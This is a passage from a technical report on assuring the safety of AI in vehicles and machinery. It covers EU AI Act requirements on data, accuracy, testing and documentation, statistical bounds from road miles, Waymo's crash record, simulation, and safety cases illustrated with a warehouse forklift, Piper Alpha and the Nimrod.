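The experiment provides good reason to have a monitor, but the researchers did not test the monitor itself. They also used data from batteries discharging at room temperature, although the worst hazard arises during charging. If the monitor reads the same voltage sensor as the network, one stuck sensor could give both a false reading. An assessor would want to see a second sensor, or a test showing that the monitor detects the fault.

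### Article 10 and the quality of data

Articles 10 and 15 apply directly to AI in infrastructure, while makers of cars and forklifts will face similar rules under the laws covering those products. Article 10 requires training and testing data to suit the system's intended purpose and to be sufficiently representative. Providers must also keep errors and gaps out of the data "to the best extent possible".

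Safety testing can require cleaner data than those words suggest. Suppose the people who label the forklift's test images make a mistake in 1 image out of 100, and the detector's true miss rate is 1 in 1,000. There are then ten labelling mistakes for every real miss, so the test result depends more on the labels than on the detector. Whether the provider must pay for a second and third round of labelling depends on what "possible" means, and the Act is as unclear about the role of cost here as it is in Article 9.

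Representative data can also hide the worst cases. For example, the detector might miss standing workers in 1 frame out of 2,000 and crouching workers in 1 out of 20. If 1% of the frames with people show someone crouching, the overall miss rate is about 1 in 1,000, and half of all the misses involve crouching workers. A representative sample from the warehouse would contain few such frames. TR 5469 therefore recommends including rare but serious events more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. This is compatible with Article 10, which requires data that are "sufficiently" representative in view of the purpose. The provider should record how it changed the proportions, because the average miss rate on the enriched data is not the miss rate in service.

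How developers divide data between the training set and the test set also affects how reliable the test results are. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Keeping all the photographs of one patient in the same set gives a better idea of how the software will perform on new patients. The forklift's developers have the same problem with video. If they put frames of the same worker in both sets, the test set will contain images nearly identical to those used in training, and the detector will seem better than it is.

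### What Article 15 leaves to the provider

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Robustness includes resilience to faults and errors, for which the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans. Cybersecurity includes protection against manipulated training data and inputs designed to fool the model. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Article into checks such as stress tests, attacks by authorised testers, monitoring for changes in the data, and calibration. It deliberately leaves out functional safety standards, so a provider that followed its list would still have to work out how the results relate to an integrity level.

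"Accuracy" has a broader meaning in the Act than in statistics, where it is the share of correct answers. In its request for European standards, the Commission explains it as the system's ability to do the task it was designed for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that this leaves to the provider, each involving a judgement about whose harm matters.

The provider has to choose what to measure. If a person is in view in 1 frame out of 500, a detector that always reports an empty aisle is right 99.8% of the time. A more useful measure is recall, the share of people that the detector finds. Precision, the share of its alarms that are real, also matters, because workers may cover the camera on a truck that keeps stopping for shadows.

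The provider must then decide how to balance recall and precision, which developers often combine into one figure, the F1 score. A detector that finds 99.9% of people, with 10% of its alarms false, scores about 0.95. So does one that finds only 90% of people but almost never raises a false alarm, even though it misses 100 times as many people. The provider could give missed people more weight, but it would then have to say how many needless stops are as bad as one missed person. Reporting the two figures separately avoids hiding that judgement in a formula, though the provider still has to make it when setting a minimum for each.

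A provider testing a detector has to choose which groups and conditions to examine. Five kinds of lighting, six postures, four types of clothing and five sizes of load make 600 combinations, so a test set of 60,000 frames spread evenly over them has 100 frames for each. Even if the frames were independent, a combination in which the detector misses 1 person in 50 would show no misses about 13% of the time. The provider therefore has to decide which combinations deserve more data, and the risk of being missed remains less certain for workers in the others.

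Finally, the provider decides what level of performance is good enough. It can compare the system with people, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether that means the average person or the best one. They also argue that the level depends on the system's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should do better than the dermatologist, while software that adds a check where there was none may be useful even if it performs less well. Similarly, a person detector backed up by a laser scanner can be less accurate than one that is the truck's only protection.

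They expect the European standard on accuracy, still in preparation, to deal mainly with procedure and leave most of these choices open. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it is uncertain whether anyone is developing them for this purpose. In the meantime, the main constraint is the documentation required by Annex IV, in which the provider must justify its measures and state the expected accuracy, both overall and for particular groups of people. Annex IV does not specifically require the provider to report how long the misses last. The forklift's maker could report a recall of 99.9%, with good figures for every group, and an inspector would still not know that the truck fails to detect someone for three or more consecutive frames several times an hour.

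## What testing and road miles can prove

If a driverless car covers a million test miles and nobody gets hurt, how much that proves depends on how likely a dangerous car would be to get the same result.

### The mileage bound

If a car has a chance *p* of causing a death in any one mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small values of *p*, this is almost exactly e^(−pn). Engineers often ask for 95% confidence, which means that a car with failure rate *p* would have no more than a 5% chance of such a clean record:

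e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and n ≈ 3 / p

The calculation assumes that every mile is equally risky and that the software stays the same. Its result does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance depends on what else the assessor knows about the car.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. They also worked out the mileage for two harder tasks:

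| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 500 years to cover 11 billion. The longer distance is needed to distinguish between two similar death rates. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and the better cars about 96, and a count of 120 can easily vary by ten or more through chance.

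A bigger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect. If the cars were 80% safer, the same kind of test would need about 580 million.

### Software that must almost never fail

The same bound applies to hours of operation. The forklift's stopping function is limited to one dangerous failure in a million hours, and showing by testing alone that it meets this limit takes three million hours without a failure. One forklift running continuously would need about 340 years, but a thousand could do it in four months. For an airliner's most critical functions, the usual target is one failure in a billion hours, and a thousand aircraft would need more than 300 years to show that they meet it.

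Butler and Finelli described this problem in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They argued that engineers cannot avoid it by running several separately written programs side by side, because the programs would have to fail independently, and showing that they do would itself take more testing than is feasible.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and the assessor has no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failing is only about one in two.

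### Adding earlier evidence

Assessors usually have other evidence, such as earlier test results and the quality of the development process. In Bayesian statistics, they express this evidence as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as the miles accumulate. But few assessors could justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend and calculate with whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the system.

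Salako and Muhammad give the formulas for a safety monitor, which can be adapted to miles. Suppose the assessor is confident to degree *a* that the car's failure rate is no higher than a target *t*, and wants to show that it is no higher than a limit *b*. The most sceptical prior puts the rate at exactly *t* if the assessor is right and just above *b* if not. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence is at least:

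a / (a + (1 − a) e^(−(b − t)n))

If the limit is the human death rate and the target is a tenth of it, an assessor who starts 90% confident needs about 76 million miles without a death to reach 95%, compared with 275 million under the basic bound. One who starts at 50% needs 300 million, slightly more than the basic bound. The method therefore reduces the required mileage only for assessors who already have strong evidence, which gives manufacturers an incentive to find an assessor who starts at 90%.

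Detailed records matter more after a failure. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor checks the driving software's plans and can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. They suppose that it makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. If the assessor distinguishes the two kinds of failure, restoring 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion more correct decisions. If the log shows only that a failure occurred, the calculation requires about a thousandth as many, so less detailed records make the monitor look more reliable.

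In one of their cases, no amount of further success is enough. The assessor there cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never make one of the two kinds of error, so if the monitor does make that kind of error, the sceptical reading is that it was never good and had been lucky. When the log doesn't record the type of failure, an assessor can stay conservative by calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result.

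Salako and Muhammad also considered an assessor who doubts that the decisions are independent. The assessor's confidence rises with the first failure-free decisions but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may mean that conditions were easy throughout, in which case it is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle hard ones.

### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence from the road comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

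| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain differences this large. A standard calculation of random variation in Waymo's counts gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes. The interval for serious crashes is wider, about 85% to 99%, because there were so few of them.

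The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, the main one covering 56.7 million miles (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). They found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The newer data follow the same pattern, with 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93%, so these data show no sign of the shift in risk from passengers to pedestrians that worries Koopman and Widen.

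Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study, allows a rough check. It counted human drivers' crashes, excluding those on freeways, in four urban areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024. Those drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. By the basic bound, a fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does no worse. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, about twice that distance, but this would be enough only if its cars had been in no more than one fatal crash, whoever was at fault.

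### Objections to the comparison

The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmark partly accounts for this by excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

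The weighting strongly affects the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 in the wider urban area. Part of the gap arises because Waymo raises its figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo operates on busier streets, while the wider area includes Oakland and surrounding places.

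Without either adjustment, Waymo's overall rate is 0.67, compared with the 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers across the four areas. That is a reduction of 55% instead of 82%. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its figure includes minor injuries that human drivers might never have reported.

Another objection is that average drivers set a low standard. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, which used drivers of recent car models as a stricter benchmark. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers overall.

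Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, dealt with the reporting problem differently. Driverless car companies had to report almost any contact, however slight, to the US road safety regulator. The researchers took 977 such incidents involving several companies and removed about a quarter, for example because they happened on private land or were not really crashes. They then read the descriptions of the other 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

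That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than for human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, with an interval of 68% to 89%. This is reassuringly close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, because the two studies adjusted the data in different ways. But the researchers had to use judgement when reading the descriptions, and they knew that they were reading about driverless cars. The data on some groups were also too sparse for a precise estimate. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, so the rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than for human drivers to almost four times as high.

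Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries, since nobody was in the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 crashes. But Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%, so empty cars can account for only a small part of the difference.

The objection about mixed software versions is harder to answer. Waymo pools all its driverless miles since the service began, although it has changed both software and hardware many times. It replies that most of the miles are recent and that researchers also pool different versions when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the average effect of the service so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next release. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and only two serious ones. If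 a new version drove that far, a general decline in safety would soon show up, but a new fault that occasionally killed someone might not. Waymo does not rely on the crash record to approve a release, but uses it later to check the tests and arguments behind the approval.

Finally, Waymo wrote the main papers about its own product. It publishes its data for others to check, and the crash reports come from a mandatory federal scheme. The IIHS study adds an outside check, but it is not completely independent, because it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and two of its authors had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind.

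More seriously, there are no comparable figures for the rest of the industry. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. A company with a poor record has little reason to do the same, so Waymo's results don't show how safe its competitors are. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require mileage reports from every operator.

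### Scenarios and simulation

Most miles are uneventful, so driving on public roads is a slow way to test how a car handles danger. In scenario-based testing, engineers take situations from crash records, road data and hazard analyses and recreate them on a track or in a simulator. They vary details such as a pedestrian's speed or the lighting. Some scenarios represent ordinary traffic, and others are deliberately difficult.

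Like results on test data enriched with rare events, results from difficult scenarios need correcting before they give a crash rate for the road. One way to do this is importance sampling. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 10,000 miles of real driving, and the simulator makes it happen every 10 miles. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the car hits the pedestrian 20 times in 100,000 simulated miles, the estimated rate is:

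20 × 0.001 / 100,000 = 2 in 10 million miles

A simulator that copied ordinary traffic would need about 100 million miles to produce the same 20 crashes. The estimated crash rate will be wrong if the assumed figure for how often pedestrians step out is wrong. If they actually step out once in 2,000 miles, the true rate is five times higher than the estimate. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for firmer statistical foundations for this kind of testing, including rules for when to stop a test and for estimating the remaining risk.

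Waymo's researchers used crash records to reconstruct fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator, then replaced a human driver with their system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These are good results, but the test covers only situations in which human drivers crashed, and software may fail in situations that any driver would find easy.

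Scenario tests can expose a poor system quickly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. Autoware showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average driver. The tests also found previously unknown dangerous scenarios.

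Engineers also have to validate the simulator, usually by running the same scenario on a track and comparing the results. They might drive the forklift towards a crouching dummy 200 times, then check whether the simulated forklift detects the dummy at similar distances and stops in a similar space. If the real camera misses the dummy in 10 runs and the simulated one never does, the simulated images are probably too clean. Engineers can make this comparison only for scenarios they can safely stage, but they want the simulator mainly for those they can't. Ullrich and colleagues therefore recommend moving gradually from simulation to real driving, improving both the simulator and the vehicle along the way.

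Road data can depend on simulation too. When a safety monitor makes the car brake and no collision follows, the log does not show whether the car would otherwise have hit someone. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other road users might have reacted. A record of "correct" interventions therefore depends partly on a model, and Salako and Muhammad's statistical method does not account for errors in that model.

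### What the Act requires of testing

Article 9(6) of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems to find the most suitable risk management measures, and to make sure the systems perform consistently and meet the Act's requirements. Article 9(8) requires them to test before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act does not specify a metric, threshold or confidence level. Two providers could both set a threshold of one missed person in 10,000 encounters, but one might test 30,000 encounters and the other only 1,000, both without a failure. At 95% confidence, the second test would show only that the system misses fewer than about 1 person in 330.

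Setting the threshold in advance stops a provider from adjusting it to fit the results, but the provider can still repeat the test. A system that misses exactly 1 person in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. If the provider responds to each failed test with a fix that doesn't work and then tests again, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 40%. An authority would therefore need to see every attempt, including the failed ones.

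Article 9(7) allows providers to test in real-world conditions under Article 60, which at first covered only the uses listed in Annex III. In July 2026, the European Union extended Article 60 to products in Section A of Annex I. A member state that allows such tests for Section B products under Article 60a must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before putting the framework into effect. The provider must also agree a test plan with the responsible authority.

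Article 60a also imports several conditions from Article 60, including a six-month limit that the provider can extend by another six months. Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover about 360,000 miles in six months. If they had no crashes, the basic bound would rule out a rate above about 8 per million miles, twice the rate of police-reported crashes Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers. Such a trial would expose a system as poor as Autoware within a day or two and could provide data for checking a simulator, but it could not show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

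Another imported condition is that test subjects give informed consent. The Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test. A passenger who signs up for a ride clearly participates, but the Act does not specify whether a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car does.

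## Safety cases and the Act's technical documentation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Test results, failure rates and hazard lists do not show this by themselves, so the maker has to explain why they are sufficient when taken together. An assurance case is the same kind of argument, but it may also cover other properties, such as security or reliability.

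### A safety case for the forklift

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the forklift stops for people". The context defines the claim's terms, including which forklift, warehouse and people it covers. The argument explains why the main claim follows from several smaller ones, and the evidence directly supports the smallest claims. Assumptions are statements accepted without proof.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces this structure to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described it in the 1950s. Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning the evidence makes the claim probable but cannot prove it. A good argument therefore also covers the circumstances in which the claim would be false.

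Many engineers draw these arguments as diagrams in goal structuring notation (GSN), which calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions". A small example for the forklift, written as a table, might look like this:

| Label | Element | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The forklift stops before it touches a person in its path | |
| C1 | Context | It drives in dry, mapped aisles at up to 5 km/h | G1 |
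| C2 | Context | "In its path" means at least 4 metres ahead when the person comes into view | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Add up the distances the truck covers while it detects, decides and brakes | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | Nothing covers the camera | S1 |
| G2 | Goal | The detector finds anyone within 4 metres in half a second at most | S1 |
| G3 | Goal | The controller orders braking within a tenth of a second | S1 |
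| G4 | Goal | The brakes stop the loaded truck within 1 metre | S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Image tests in which the detector found 99.9% of people | G2 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Timing tests and a failure-rate calculation | G3 |
| Sn3 | Solution | Fifty braking tests with a full load | G4 |

At 5 km/h, the truck covers about 0.7 metres in half a second and 0.14 metres in a tenth of a second. Adding 1 metre for braking, it stops after about 1.8 metres, which seems to leave plenty of room. A reviewer should still object to several parts of this argument:

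- C2 leaves out anyone who steps into the aisle closer to the truck. If a worker comes out from behind some boxes 1.5 metres ahead, the truck hits them even though G2, G3 and G4 are all true.
- S1 treats the person as standing still. The truck needs about two seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 5 km/h covers 2.8 metres in that time. Together they cover more than 4 metres, so they collide.
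- A1 is doubtful, because workers may hang a coat over the camera.
- Sn1 does not match G2. The share of people found in separate images does not show how long the detector can lose sight of one person.
- Sn3 may describe new brakes, and the truck will also run on worn ones.

Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a log in which the detector missed a crouching worker for two seconds. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that a claim follows from its support. The objection to Sn1 is undercutting, because G2 may be true but the image tests don't show it. The reviewer should also look for hazards that the case omits, such as a load sliding off the forks when the truck brakes hard.

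### From oil platforms to robotaxis

British regulators made safety cases compulsory after a series of disasters. In July 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Offshore rules at the time were detailed and prescriptive. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp write in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that these rules encouraged companies to comply instead of assessing the risks of their own platforms.

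A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen recommended a different approach, and HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the resulting rules. Operators had to submit a safety case for each installation and show that they had reduced the risk from major accidents to as low as reasonably practicable. After November 1995, they could not legally operate an installation until HSE had accepted its safety case. Railways also came under a safety case regime after a crash at Clapham Junction in London. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) attributes the crash to a signal failure caused by poor working practices.

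Developers of autonomous systems now use safety cases too. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires an assurance case for the system's whole life cycle. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 among the standards that promote assurance cases. Waymo published its approach in 2023. It covers hazards from the vehicle's design, driving behaviour and operation in service, and calls for updating the safety case as evidence accumulates.

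A safety case can become too large to handle. McGeorge and Glomsrud tried to write a single safety case for their autonomous ferry and found that it needed too many claims with too many dependencies between them. Some of the companies involved also did not want to share their details. McGeorge and Glomsrud therefore divided the case into modules, so that one company's guarantee can satisfy another's assumption.

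### The ExamAI proposal

ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, proposed assurance cases as a way to approve AI that functional safety standards in effect exclude. Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that engineers use a function's integrity level to look up suitable software measures in tables, but those tables were written for conventional programs.

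Adding tables for machine learning to the standards would not be enough. The standards do not state how effective their software measures have to be, because their failure targets cover only random hardware faults, so nobody can check whether a new measure for AI is as effective as the existing ones for conventional software. Adler and Klaes also point out that SIL 4, the strictest level, allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, while they put the error rate of typical classification models between one in 10 and one in 1,000.

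That comparison overstates the problem for most machines. The forklift's grade corresponds to SIL 2, whose limit is a hundred times less strict. An error on one image is also not the same as a failure to stop, so we cannot judge from the error rate alone whether a model is good enough.

Instead of tables, Adler and Klaes propose a general argument that a maker would adapt to its product:

1. Conventional software cannot reasonably do the job.
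2. Other parts of the system limit the harm when the model is wrong.
3. The developers have reduced dangerous errors as far as reasonably practicable.
4. The remaining error rate meets a set target.

The forklift's maker might fail at the first step, showing that it needs a learned detector, because a laser scanner without AI could stop the truck. A maker that did need one would have to state the conditions the detector depends on. For example, an infrared camera detects workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes, so the warehouse might have to restrict what they wear.

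Adler and Klaes discussed the proposal with companies, accident insurers and standards bodies, and report several difficulties. Two auditors may judge the same argument differently, and there is no well-founded way to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Suppliers want to protect their designs, and very few people are expert in both safety and data science. A checklist can also be quicker and cheaper than a safety argument. These are serious difficulties, but a checklist saves money only if someone knows what to put on it, and there is no agreement yet on what a checklist for learned components should contain.

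### How a safety case failed on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's manufacturer. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the inquiry's finding that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

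*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that nobody at the aircraft's home base helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks unresolved or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

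Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer whose criticism Hawkins summarises, argues more generally that people who write a safety case starting from the conclusion that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence that doesn't. The risk is greater if they start writing after the design is finished, because any serious problem they find will then be expensive to fix. Haddon-Cave makes a similar point about GSN. He has seen diagrams yards long and warns that their complexity gives false comfort.

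He nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases. He wanted them shorter, written in-house with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. British regulators have kept safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on air system safety cases, still teaches claims, arguments and evidence, but also includes a chapter on lessons from the Nimrod.

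### Making room for doubt

Hawkins counters confirmation bias by having authors challenge their own safety argument at every level before they develop it further. They can respond by refuting the challenge, changing the system or the argument, providing more reason for confidence, adding a duty for the operator, or monitoring for the problem in service. For example, the forklift's maker could answer the objection about a person walking towards the truck by extending the detection range to 5 metres, but would then have to test the detector again at that distance.

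Hawkins demonstrates the method on an insulin pump. In the example, the team writing the safety case finds a report of allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard missing from their list. They add it, but because the list may have other gaps, they also review how they compiled it and plan a way for users to report new hazards. Hawkins recommends keeping such challenges in the file even after the team has dealt with them, so that readers can see what the team considered.

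People who write a safety case may still overlook doubts that an outsider would raise, so Hawkins also includes independent review. Its value depends on what the reviewer examines. According to Haddon-Cave, auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had told the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate.

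By November 1995, HSE had accepted all 225 safety cases it had assessed for existing offshore installations, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. Many operators had to commit to major improvements before their cases were accepted, so the lack of refusals does not necessarily mean the reviews were lenient.

Other doubts can be settled only in service. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements attached to particular claims or assumptions. The warehouse could count how often the detector loses someone for more than half a second, or how often people first appear less than 4 metres ahead. If the second figure were high, C2 would exclude a common danger and the maker would have to revise the case. The detector cannot count people it fails to detect, so these measurements need another source, such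 as ceiling cameras.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little good evidence for or against the value of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, reviewed the research and concluded that the empirical evidence in favour is weak. Most of it is interviews, opinions and accounts of individual projects. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method was developed, so they had no obvious reason to play down its benefits.

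The offshore industry has the most data. In HSE's interim evaluation, managers generally supported the regulations, and workers felt more confident about safety. But only 9 of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and most of the others credited the Cullen report. HSE also estimated that the average risk to an individual had fallen by about 70%, but it based this on risk calculations in a sample of the safety cases, so the estimate would have left out any hazard the operators had overlooked.

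Acheampong and colleagues used recorded leaks of oil and gas, which are better evidence because they happened. Leaks fell between 1995 and 2011, even after allowing for differences such as the age, type and location of installations. But the regulations took effect in 1993, so the data do not show how leaks were changing beforehand, and the study has no comparison group of similar platforms without safety cases.

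A master's thesis by Ali found no reduction in incidents after a company introduced voluntary safety cases on six drilling rigs. Six rigs are too few to reveal an effect on rare disasters, and a safety case that no regulator has to accept may get less attention. The evidence is compatible with a benefit from compulsory safety cases, but it can't separate that benefit from the effects of new equipment, stricter inspection and the shock of Piper Alpha.

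Habli and colleagues suggest comparing safety cases with rival methods, such as a detailed hazard log, in real projects. They consider it plausible that a more rigorous argument would help more with an aircraft that taxis by itself than with a conventional wheel-braking system, because engineers already understand the brakes well.

### Annex IV item by item

The technical documentation that Article 11 requires must demonstrate that the system meets Articles 9 to 15, as *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) notes. Annex IV lists the minimum contents in nine items. Article 11 does not bind the forklift's maker directly, but most of the items have a counterpart in a safety case like the forklift's:

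| Annex IV item | Counterpart in a safety case |
|---|---|
| 1. General description, including purpose, versions, hardware and instructions | Context |
| 2. Design and development, including data, key assumptions, oversight, cybersecurity and signed test reports | Evidence and some assumptions |
| 3. Capabilities, limits, accuracy and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Claims about performance, and known exceptions |
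| 4. Why the performance metrics are appropriate | Part of the argument |
| 5. Risk management system under Article 9 | Hazard list and criteria for acceptable risk |
| 6. Changes during the system's life | Revision history |
| 7. Standards applied, or other solutions used | Support for the methods chosen |
| 8. EU declaration of conformity | None |
| 9. Monitoring plan after sale | Safety performance indicators |

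Annex IV requires the provider to supply parts of a safety argument, such as the reasons for its main design choices (item 2) and a justification of its metrics (item 4). But no item requires it to explain how the test reports, risk file and descriptions together show that the system is safe enough. An inspector could receive a complete file on the forklift and still have to work out the stopping distance alone, and might never notice that the calculation fails for a person walking towards the truck.

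A court could decide that a provider cannot "demonstrate" compliance without such an argument. But if every document listed in Annex IV is present, the Annex gives an authority little basis for insisting on one. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Annex IV into questions for providers and shows how a small addition can help. Where the Annex requires a description of how a system interacts with outside components, the paper adds a question about whether those interactions could affect the system's functioning or compliance.

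### From legal requirements to checks

Buscemi and colleagues offer a more complete way to organise the file. They group the Act's duties under 11 headings, divide these into 48 smaller requirements and match them with 66 checks. Only 13 of the checks test the system or its data. The other 53, which they call controls, include confirming that a procedure exists or that someone keeps a record. They list five checks for technical documentation, the last of which is a map linking each legal duty to its evidence.

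They tried the method with the Swedish truck maker Scania, on AI that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The map links the Act's requirements to items such as stress-test results, oversight logs and descriptions of the data. This would save an inspector a lot of searching, but the map does not show whether the evidence is strong enough. For example, the developers tested early models under heavy simulated network traffic, which counts towards the requirement on resilience. An inspector would also need to know whether an attack that the AI missed could interfere with the brakes.

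A safety case could supply that missing reasoning, and Article 11 does not prevent a provider from using one as the core of its documentation. The provider could put the claim "this system meets Articles 9 to 15" at the top, with a smaller claim for each Article, and attach the Annex IV documents as evidence. The forklift argument would support the claims about risk management and robustness. Quality management under Article 17 would need its own procedures, including one for keeping the technical documentation current.

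An ordinary safety case would fall short of the Act in other respects. It could show that the forklift rarely hits anyone but not cover whether the camera intrudes on workers' privacy, so the provider would need separate claims about fundamental rights. It could omit automatic logs or detailed records of the training data, which the Act requires even if they make no difference to the safety argument. The provider would also have to add the declaration of conformity and much of the descriptive material.

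The combined file could also have the problems that Haddon-Cave found. Article 11 requires the file to be ready by the date of sale, so a provider can write all of it after the design is finished. The Act also does not require the provider to record objections to its own argument. Most suppliers of AI for infrastructure assess their own systems, so nobody outside the company has to read the file before the system goes into service.

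## Human oversight, safe fallback and monitoring in service

Once a system is in service, the Act relies on people to catch problems that were not identified in the technical file. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret the output, override it, and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

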